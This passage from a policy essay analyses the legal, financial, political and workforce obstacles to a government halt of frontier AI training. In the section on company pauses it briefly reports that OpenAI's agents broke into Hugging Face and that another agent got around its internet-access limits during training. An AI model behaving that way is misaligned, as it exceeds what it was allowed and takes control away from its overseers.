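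Defense Distributed lost because it had not described its files in enough detail, so the court never decided whether they were speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improves technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection if judges consider their code expressive. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code is speech. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that New Jersey initially declined to respond, then filed a response on 25 November at the justices' request. If the justices take the case, their ruling could affect AI companies more than any of the earlier rulings.

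Under Krause's test, a training run has the weakest claim to protection because it is a computation inside a data center that communicates nothing to anyone. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, another appeals court held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech when the computer is the only audience.

A company's best reply would be that the government cannot escape the First Amendment by interfering before any speech is produced. It could compare training a model to building a printing press, and cite the Supreme Court's 1983 decision striking down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few newspapers. But a limit based on computing power would apply equally to a model that designed proteins and one that wrote political essays, which makes it look much less like an attack on the press.

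It is less clear whether publishing a model's weights is protected speech. Nobody can read billions of numbers as they would read source code, and the numbers mostly serve to run the model. But researchers do study and modify published weights, and share them so others can check their work. EFF, the digital rights group that brought one of the encryption cases, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old encryption controls.

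Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects an AI model's output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally does, partly because users have a right to receive information and to use AI for their own speech. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that it does not, because no person is communicating anything through the output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

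Even if a model is speech, the government may be able to restrict it. In the DVD case, the judges treated the code as speech but upheld the law because it was aimed at what the code did. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The justices assumed the law affected speech but accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. AI companies under American control would not raise that concern, so the government would have to show a danger in the models themselves.

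### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

The government struggles most when it tries to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 it failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), it briefly stopped The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used public sources and interviews, but the government said the article contained restricted data.

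Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He reasoned that a mistaken order would seriously damage free speech, but that mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The Atomic Energy Act also expressly allowed the government to seek such an order, whereas Congress had passed no comparable law for the Pentagon Papers. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published much the same information, so no higher court reviewed Warren's decision.

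United States v. Progressive (1979) is weak support for blocking the release of a model, because it produced only a preliminary ruling by a trial judge. Unless the model revealed nuclear secrets, the government could not rely on the Atomic Energy Act and would be closer to its position in 1971, when it failed to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers. The government dropped the Progressive case after others published similar information. An order against an AI developer would likewise achieve very little once someone else had published the model's weights.

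Officials would have the weakest legal case if they punished a company for its opinions. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the administration had done so. Officials' conduct also undermined their claim that the company was a threat. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic's help, and just afterwards the Pentagon told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A safety order would therefore be harder to defend in court if the president had first insulted the company on social media.

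Free speech claims could also weaken the transparency rules that a halt might depend on. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may be unconstitutional, and describe California as an early test. A duty to report confidentially to a regulator is probably easier to defend than a duty to publish, because the company doesn't have to say anything in public.

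### Orders without reasons

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. The government must usually tell a company what it plans to do and why, and let the company respond. Judges weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake that a better procedure would avoid, and the government's need to act without that procedure.

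Lin held that the Pentagon had also violated this rule by damaging Anthropic's reputation and barring it from work it previously had a right to compete for, without giving it a chance to object. A four-page memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a war. Anthropic later showed that it could not access the models once the Pentagon had installed them, and that the Pentagon tested each one before installing it. The government did not dispute this in court. The Pentagon might have cleared up the mistake if it had written to Anthropic and waited a week for a reply.

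Lin relied partly on an 18 August ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington on the Pentagon's decision to list Hesai as a Chinese military company. Unless officials can show a particular need for urgency, they must notify the organization, disclose their unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before they act. They can withhold classified evidence.

The government can act with little or no warning in a real emergency. For instance, it may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without notice so that the group can't move it first. Officials could have defended the 90-minute deadline in Lutnick's letter by arguing that hackers might exploit the weakness in Fable 5 that night. Giving no reasons afterwards would have been harder to justify.

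The Cato Institute argues that because officials need not publish their reasons, a company "has no way to turn to the courts." Anthropic's victory in California suggests that this is too strong, because Lin made the government produce its reasons and they turned out to be poor. But Cato is right that an unexplained threat can work without reaching a judge. Cato reports that Emil Michael, now vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate."

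A general law largely avoids the problem, because the Supreme Court has not required legislators to hear each person affected by a rule that applies to many since *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). Congress could therefore limit all training above a certain size without giving Anthropic a hearing. An order against a single model would need a fairer procedure, and the FRONTIER Act's written findings and hearings would probably be enough.

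### Limits in other countries

Other democracies also protect owners, sometimes less generously. When Britain nationalized its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977, former owners complained that they were paid far less than the companies were worth. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them in *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), holding that a government may pay less than full market value when it nationalizes an industry. British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament. Germany's constitutional court can strike down legislation, but in the case over the country's nuclear phase-out it mostly made the government pay compensation and let the reactors close.

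Foreign investors may have further rights under investment treaties, which let them take a government to international arbitration. Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed about $970 million from the United States after California banned a gasoline additive made with its product. The arbitrators rejected the claim in 2005, holding that a government does not normally owe compensation for a nondiscriminatory rule with a public purpose unless it had promised the investor not to regulate. When investors win, arbitrators usually award money and leave the law in place, so treaties can make a halt more expensive but rarely prevent one.

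### Which limits would block a halt

If Congress passed a law limiting all large training runs for safety reasons, the courts would probably uphold it. The government's authority to impose the limit would no longer be in doubt, the argument that a limit on training violates free speech is weak, and a temporary ban would probably not be a taking that requires compensation. The greatest legal risk would come from added provisions, such as a ban on publishing research, which courts could strike down, or a demand that companies surrender their model weights, which courts could make the government pay for.

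Courts could well strike down entirely a presidential order that no statute authorizes, however serious the danger. They could also block an order against one company if officials give no reasons or seem to be punishing a critic, although officials could often correct the procedure and try again.

A president could unlawfully halt an AI company's work for a few weeks before losing in court, but a halt lasting years would need Congress. A trial judge ruled against Truman three weeks after his seizure of the steel mills, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court did not decide the case until 55 days after the seizure. Justice Black noted doubts about whether owners could claim compensation for an unauthorized taking, so an AI company that obeyed an illegal order for that long might not recover its losses.

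## Investors, spending commitments and political influence

The courts would probably uphold a law limiting all large training runs, but Congress would have to pass it first, and many people would lose money if it did.

An AI developer orders computing power years before it knows how much it will need, and often commits to paying for it even if it goes unused. It expects to cover the bill by selling models it hasn't trained yet. If a government stops the training, the company still owes the money but may lose the sales. The company, its shareholders, its lenders and its computer suppliers therefore all have a strong reason to resist a halt. Officials who fear a stock market crash or a string of bankruptcies may decide not to order one.

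### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In September Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Its report, which appears in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, says that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80 percent of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The largest agreements were these:

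| Partner | Amount | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not, unless one side defaults |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No, it must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |

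The four agreements that Anthropic cannot easily leave total about $414 billion, which accounts for the 80 percent. The rest is the xAI deal and about $20 billion of capacity from the chipmaker AMD.

The total has since grown. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that this figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year and $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). These later totals cover more agreements and a longer period than the September draft, so the 80 percent figure cannot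 be applied to them.

Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and at the end of June the company had only about $10.8 billion in remaining contracted revenue. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 and grew by 47 percent in the third. Between those quarters, the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

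### How long Anthropic could survive a slowdown

Anthropic has a lot of cash, so it could probably afford to stop for a month, despite what these numbers suggest. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. In November it raised about $79 billion for itself in the public offering and $26 billion in the private sale alongside it. Together these come to roughly $237 billion, before subtracting whatever it has spent since June.

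If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year, it would take in $288 billion by the end of 2030 and owe $452 billion for computing. Its other expenses ran at about $16 billion a year in the first half of 2026, and at that rate they would add $68 billion to its costs. The shortfall would be about $232 billion, slightly less than its cash. If sales fell by half instead, the money would run out during 2029. This crude calculation leaves out interest, taxes and everything owed after 2030, but it suggests that a halt of six months or a year would not bankrupt the company.

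A ban on training alone would hurt even less at first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers made up less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, while most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic also says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could turn some training machines over to paying customers and might make more money for a few months. The harm would come later, when customers began to find its models out of date or a foreign rival offered better ones.

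Other firms may be less able to absorb lost payments. Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, have agreed to rent Anthropic up to $86 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and they probably depend on Anthropic's payments much more than Google does. Congress could let developers postpone such payments during a halt, but that would only shift the loss to the suppliers and their lenders.

### Shareholders

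Share prices would react to a halt on the day officials announced it. Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares sold at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The widely reported $2 trillion valuation uses the opening price and counts employees' options and unvested shares. The $1.3 trillion valuation at the close presumably leaves those out.

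Many people will soon own part of Anthropic through index funds, without having chosen to invest in it. A research firm cited in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) estimates that these funds will buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year. Retirement savers hold many of these funds, so politicians who voted for a long halt would be reducing those people's savings. Google and Amazon have more complicated interests, because they invest in Anthropic, rent it computers and compete with it.

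Anthropic's prospectus lists "sweeping regulatory responses" to an AI accident anywhere in the industry as a risk to the business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This disclosure to investors would weaken any later claim for compensation, but it probably wouldn't stop shareholders from lobbying.

OpenAI has not yet gone public, for reasons that changed over the summer. In June, Sam Altman was reportedly considering a delay until 2027 to seek a $1 trillion valuation, and the report hurt the shares of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September, OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing and cited safety (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*). Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle,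 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Both explanations may be true. OpenAI's business has recovered since, with annualized revenue up 70 percent in the third quarter (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

### What the directors may give up

Anthropic's directors must weigh profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware law protects these decisions if they are informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved them. A shareholder who sued because they thought a six-month pause wasted money would very likely lose.

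The same law is little help to someone who wants the directors to be more careful. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance competing interests, so members of the public who fear the technology have no right to sue. Public benefit status also does not release a company from its contracts. If Anthropic stopped training because it believed this was best for humanity, Google could still demand its $111 billion.

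Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* describes the founders' voting company as a way to insulate the leaders from market forces. It protects them from being outvoted but doesn't remove their interest in the share price. At the offering price, the seven founders' combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion, though they have pledged to give most of their wealth away. The trustees who elect most of the board have no such stake. However, thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the trustees may not have final control.

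### Lobbying and elections

Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying on all issues, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a group that spends on elections and opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife gave the group $25 million that year and the same amount to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump.

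In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The industry's largest donors therefore do not all share the same political goals, and some of their spending cancels out.

The AI industry's political efforts have had mixed results. In the Illinois primaries in March, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In November voters elected a large Democratic majority that The Korea Times describes as skeptical of data centers. The industry also lost in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Several large technology companies had wanted the ban.

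Companies have had more success weakening particular bills. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed a California safety bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's governor removed a ban on releasing dangerous models from the RAISE Act before signing it. Both states eventually enacted reporting duties, but the provisions closest to a power to stop a model were among those that were dropped. Lobbying was probably one reason, though both governors also worried about driving a valuable industry elsewhere, and they might have had that worry without any donations.

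### Chief executives who asked to slow down

Investors' money does not decide everything, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown two months before the company's record share sale. In "We Must Pace the Frontier," published on 12 September, he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety work (Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Altman and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, both endorsed his call.

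Some companies had already paused some of their work. On 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the later training of its newest models. It delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used outside tools. It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in tests.

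Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Later, eleven days after its shares began trading, it decided to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks of computing costs about $8 billion at the rate Anthropic is due to pay over the next year, although it could use most of the machines for something else.

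These pauses were short, and most followed an embarrassing failure, but they are still evidence that a company with investors can stop. None of the companies went bankrupt, and Anthropic's investors paid more than the company had first asked for its shares, even though its chief executive wanted to slow down. The investors may have doubted that a slowdown would happen.

The companies also asked for more regulation than the government wanted. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and Anthropic had drafted a bill. On 29 September President Trump instead signed the voluntary accord on audits and internal controls with Anthropic and five other companies. Each company also promised to make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court, and it left the companies to decide how fast to train models.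 The same day he promised never to "stifle" AI. The White House was a bigger obstacle to a slowdown than several of the companies were, unless the companies' money had helped form its views.

### Reasons to doubt them

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that promise with regular risk reports, some outside review and safety goals that the company describes as nonbinding. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month at a valuation of $380 billion, and sees a pattern of the company's commitments loosening as its valuation rose.

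Anthropic was raising money so often that almost any policy change would have come close to a funding round, so the timing is only weak evidence of investor influence. Competition explains the change at least as well. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead, since a rival could otherwise overtake it. thezvi finds the same condition in the prospectus, where Anthropic commits itself to outside evaluators but treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. Its six-week delay went a little further than that. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause under his leadership, so a government would be unwise to rely on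 the new promise.

People have long suspected that big companies ask for rules in order to keep small ones out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, when he was the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of using fear to get such rules. The charge fits some proposals better than others. Licensing would favor companies that can afford lawyers and long delays. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall only on large developers, so a small competitor would gain from them. But the original bill would also have replaced stricter state rules, which would have benefited large developers considerably.

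A coordinated slowdown would tend to preserve the current ranking of AI companies, and Anthropic is near the top. That gives Amodei a commercial reason to want one, in addition to his stated reason. The motive may not matter much. DuPont accepted a treaty on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the substitutes, and the treaty still worked. Congress would still need to check that a bill written with the companies' help would restrict their plans, not just describe their current practices.

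### The interests behind state weapons

Government weapons programs also have people who benefit from them. The armed services want the weapons, contractors want the work, and members of Congress want the jobs in their districts. Defense companies spend well over $100 million a year lobbying in Washington, far more than OpenAI and Anthropic spent combined in 2025.

Such interests have sometimes overturned a president's decision. In January 1971 the Nixon administration ordered the last two plutonium reactors at Hanford to close. One of them, N Reactor, also supplied steam to a power station. Residents campaigned to save it with the help of the state's two senators, and the government let it restart that year, and it ran until 1987. Little more than a year before the Hanford order, Nixon had prevailed against employees of the biological weapons program and closed it.

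Supporters of a weapon can also demand spending in return for accepting limits on it. When President Obama needed Senate votes in 2010 for New START, a treaty with Russia that limited nuclear warheads, he promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and plants that maintain them. In 2024 the Pentagon kept its new Sentinel missile even though its estimated cost had risen by 81 percent to about $141 billion. Senators from states with missile bases had defended the missile for years.

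President Carter stopped the private reprocessing plant at Barnwell in April 1977 and canceled the B-1 bomber that June. The Air Force wanted the bomber, whose main contractor, Rockwell, had suppliers in nearly every state, and Congress kept paying for test flights. In October 1981 President Reagan reversed both decisions within a week of each other. The Air Force got 100 bombers, but Barnwell stayed shut. Its owners no longer expected a profit and would have had to risk their own money, while the bomber's supporters needed only to persuade the government to spend public money.

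Frontier AI has supporters in the military and in Congress, as the bomber did, and paying customers, which Barnwell lacked. A government can weaken support for a weapons plant by cutting its budget or offering the town something else, as Nixon did when he gave Fort Detrick to cancer researchers. It does not control Anthropic's budget, and would have difficulty finding a substitute large enough to satisfy the company's investors. Private money therefore probably makes it harder to get Congress to agree to a long halt than to close an ordinary weapons program. The difference looks much smaller for a pause of a few months, which the companies can afford and some of their leaders have asked for.

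## Researchers who can leave

Anthropic could probably afford a halt of six months or a year, but its researchers might not wait that long. They could join another American company, take a job abroad or leave AI research altogether. If Congress limited training at every frontier developer in the country, only a job abroad would put them beyond the law's reach. Another American employer would face the same limit, and anyone who left the field would slow it down slightly.

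Researchers' moves within the country matter more when the government acts against one company. An order under the FRONTIER Act, for example, would apply to a particular model. If officials stopped a model at OpenAI, the people who had worked on it could move to Meta within weeks, and their new work would be legal until officials made a separate finding about it.

### How often researchers move

Staff often move between American laboratories. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's former chief scientist and former technology chief have each started a competitor. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that 80 percent of the people Anthropic had hired two years earlier were still there, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was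 offering pay packages of $100 million that year, according to Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*.

Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) is the largest recent study of how AI researchers move between countries. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang compared where 10,280 researchers earned their first degrees with where they work now. The researchers all had papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, gives the figures in detail.

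| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese graduates working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese graduates working in the United States | 32% | 21% |

The United States still gains far more people than it loses. In the 2025 sample, 2,300 people with foreign first degrees worked there, while only 155 American graduates worked abroad. But this method misses foreign researchers who return home, the move that matters most here. A researcher who left Beijing for a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then went home is counted the same as one who never left China. The sample also includes many students and professors, and Google is the only company among its ten largest institutions. It is therefore a better guide to AI research in general than to the few thousand people who train frontier models.

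Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, instead followed 100 individual researchers, all leading figures of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. On average, fewer than two a year left for China, during a period of visa delays, criminal investigations and pandemic travel bans.

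The pace may have picked up since. Recruiters counted more than 30 senior researchers who moved from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from single digits the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). They include Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. Recruiters have a business interest in making such moves look common, and 30 people is a small number. But Mint describes a Beijing headhunter who booked a trip to California as soon as Meta announced layoffs. Some clients had allowed him to match or beat American salaries. A halt that put researchers out of work would give recruiters like him many more candidates.

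American laboratories employ many people he might approach. Half the staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory are Chinese, according to figures from The Economist summarized in VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. About 15 percent of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-5 had Chinese degrees.

These numbers all come from years when researchers could do the most advanced work in the United States. A halt would remove that reason to stay, so past departures are a poor guide to how many people would leave. Stem cell research offers a rough comparison. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in San Francisco, left that year for Cambridge, England, but there was no mass departure. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later found that American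 output in the field fell 35 to 40 percent short of what they would have expected, mostly in the first two years. Output then recovered, partly because leading American laboratories worked with partners abroad. Bush restricted only federal money, and researchers could carry on at home with private or state funds, so a legal ban on frontier training would probably drive more people away.

### What a researcher can take along

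An AI researcher who leaves a laboratory loses access to its computers, its model weights and most of their colleagues, whereas a Bitcoin miner who left China could ship the machines and start again. A new employer in China could not easily replace the laboratory's computers, because American export controls limit how many of the best chips it can buy.

Researchers who leave a company keep their understanding of its methods and their sense of what is worth trying. Dr. Web's *Talent-Wende*, a German web article, lists what a Chinese company learns when it hires a chief scientist from a Western laboratory: how to run such a laboratory, how to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and which research questions are worth funding. Much of this never appears in a paper. If a researcher knows that a former employer spent months on an approach that failed, the new employer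 could save the same months and a lot of computing.

Weapons history suggests that such knowledge is valuable but slow to use. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a private Dutch subcontractor in the European uranium enrichment industry. In 1975 he went home to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan still needed several years, a large budget and a secret purchasing network to enrich uranium. The Soviet Union had trouble transferring knowledge even between its own facilities. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former Soviet bioweapons scientists, reports that a new plant in Kazakhstan took years to reproduce an existing anthrax weapon, even with written instructions and experienced staff.

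AI knowledge may spread faster, because software is easier to reproduce than a centrifuge and China already has skilled engineers for a returning scientist to lead. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars and built some of the best openly available models. Yang needed that money as well as his doctorate to build them. If the United States stopped frontier training and some of its researchers went abroad, foreign laboratories would catch up sooner, but not immediately.

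Stolen weights would be a much more serious loss, since the thief would have the finished model. Each company decides how well to guard against this. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should take responsibility for the security of these laboratories.

### What the law can prevent

Companies in many places use noncompete clauses to keep staff from joining a rival, but California has refused to enforce them against ordinary employees since 1872. Since 2024 the ban has also covered clauses employees signed in other states. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers on full pay for up to a year so they could not start work elsewhere. Even if California changed its law, noncompetes would add little to national restraint, because the employer decides whether to enforce them and an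 American judge has little power over someone already working in Beijing.

Trade-secret law covers documents, code and specific methods. A 2016 federal law lets a company sue a former employee who takes them, but it does not let a judge block a new job merely because of what the person knows. Theft can also be a crime. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computers to a personal account while starting a company in China. Prosecutors caught him because he had taken files and was still in California, but they could not have charged him merely for remembering how to do his job.

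Export law goes further. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Homeland Security Newswire's extract from an article by Khawam and Schnabel, reports that before the June order locked foreign employees out of two Anthropic models, officials had suggested keeping foreign staff away from frontier models at every American laboratory, but dropped the idea after companies objected. The article also warns that someone who tests whether a model can help build a weapon may receive controlled information in its answers, so the test might be a deemed export if the tester is a foreign national.

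Barring people from access can't make them forget what they have learned, and it gives them a reason to leave. In 1950 the US government took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It then kept him from leaving until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He went to China and led the development of its missiles. Khawam and Schnabel would rather have the government help companies vet people in sensitive jobs, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 already allows.

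The government can also regulate what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required American citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. Many stopped work almost at once. Gerald Yin, the founder of a Chinese maker of chip equipment, later gave up his American citizenship. The license requirement is the nearest existing model for a rule covering American researchers overseas. But Congress confined the power to listed activities, such as those that support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military and intelligence services. A job at a commercial laboratory in London or Toronto would be hard to fit into that list. Such a rule would also not apply to a Chinese researcher who had been in California on a temporary visa and gone home.

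Security clearances affect fewer researchers, because people need them only for classified work, and little commercial AI research is classified. If Congress brought frontier methods under secrecy rules like those in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, anyone who later disclosed them could be prosecuted, but researchers could still resign.

The government can use immigration law to keep foreign researchers out much more easily than to make them stay. A researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave. A halt that caused layoffs could force out some of the people the government most wanted to keep. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers,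 while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers them lucrative grants. Congress could at least extend the 60-day period during a halt.

The US Supreme Court held in 1958 that Americans' freedom to travel abroad is part of the liberty the Constitution protects. Officials can still revoke a passport on national security grounds, but they could hardly do so for an entire profession. The Chinese government faces fewer such limits. It can bar citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls and endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

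### Weapons scientists after the Soviet collapse

Weapons scientists could leave too, once the state that employed them stopped paying. In January 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, CIA director Robert Gates told Congress that hundreds of thousands of people had worked in its nuclear weapons program. He worried most about the one or two thousand who could design a bomb. Inflation had ruined their salaries, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea were possible employers. Later that year, Russian police stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea.

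The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. This center and a similar one that followed in Kyiv paid former weapons staff to do civilian research, usually at their old institutes, on subjects such as vaccines, reactor safety and pollution. Over about two decades, the Moscow center alone spent more than $800 million and supported tens of thousands of people.

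Most of the scientists stayed, but it's unclear how much the centers contributed to that. Many had families, spoke only Russian and were under watch by Russian security services. The best evidence is a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But the survey recorded only what scientists said they would consider, and those who won grants may have differed from the rest in other ways.

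The programs also sometimes paid the wrong people. In 2007 GAO reviewed a related US Energy Department program and found that more than half of the scientists on the projects it examined had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. An earlier GAO review had found that some recipients were still working on Russian weapons. A few departures may have been enough to do harm. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Researchers identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist. Danilenko denied helping with a bomb.

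Public ownership of the Soviet program therefore didn't keep its staff in place once the money ran out. AI researchers would be in a much better position at the start of a halt. Anthropic, Google and Meta could keep paying them, and many of the researchers already own valuable shares. They would be more likely to leave out of boredom or ambition than poverty, so a government would need to offer interesting work as well as a salary. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think a slowdown should encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making AI safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. That would leave most researchers with a job, a team and computers. If companies wouldn't pay for this, the government could. Supporting 2,000 researchers at $1 million each would cost $2 billion a year, less than 3 percent of what Anthropic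 alone owes for computing over the next year.

### Employees who want to slow down

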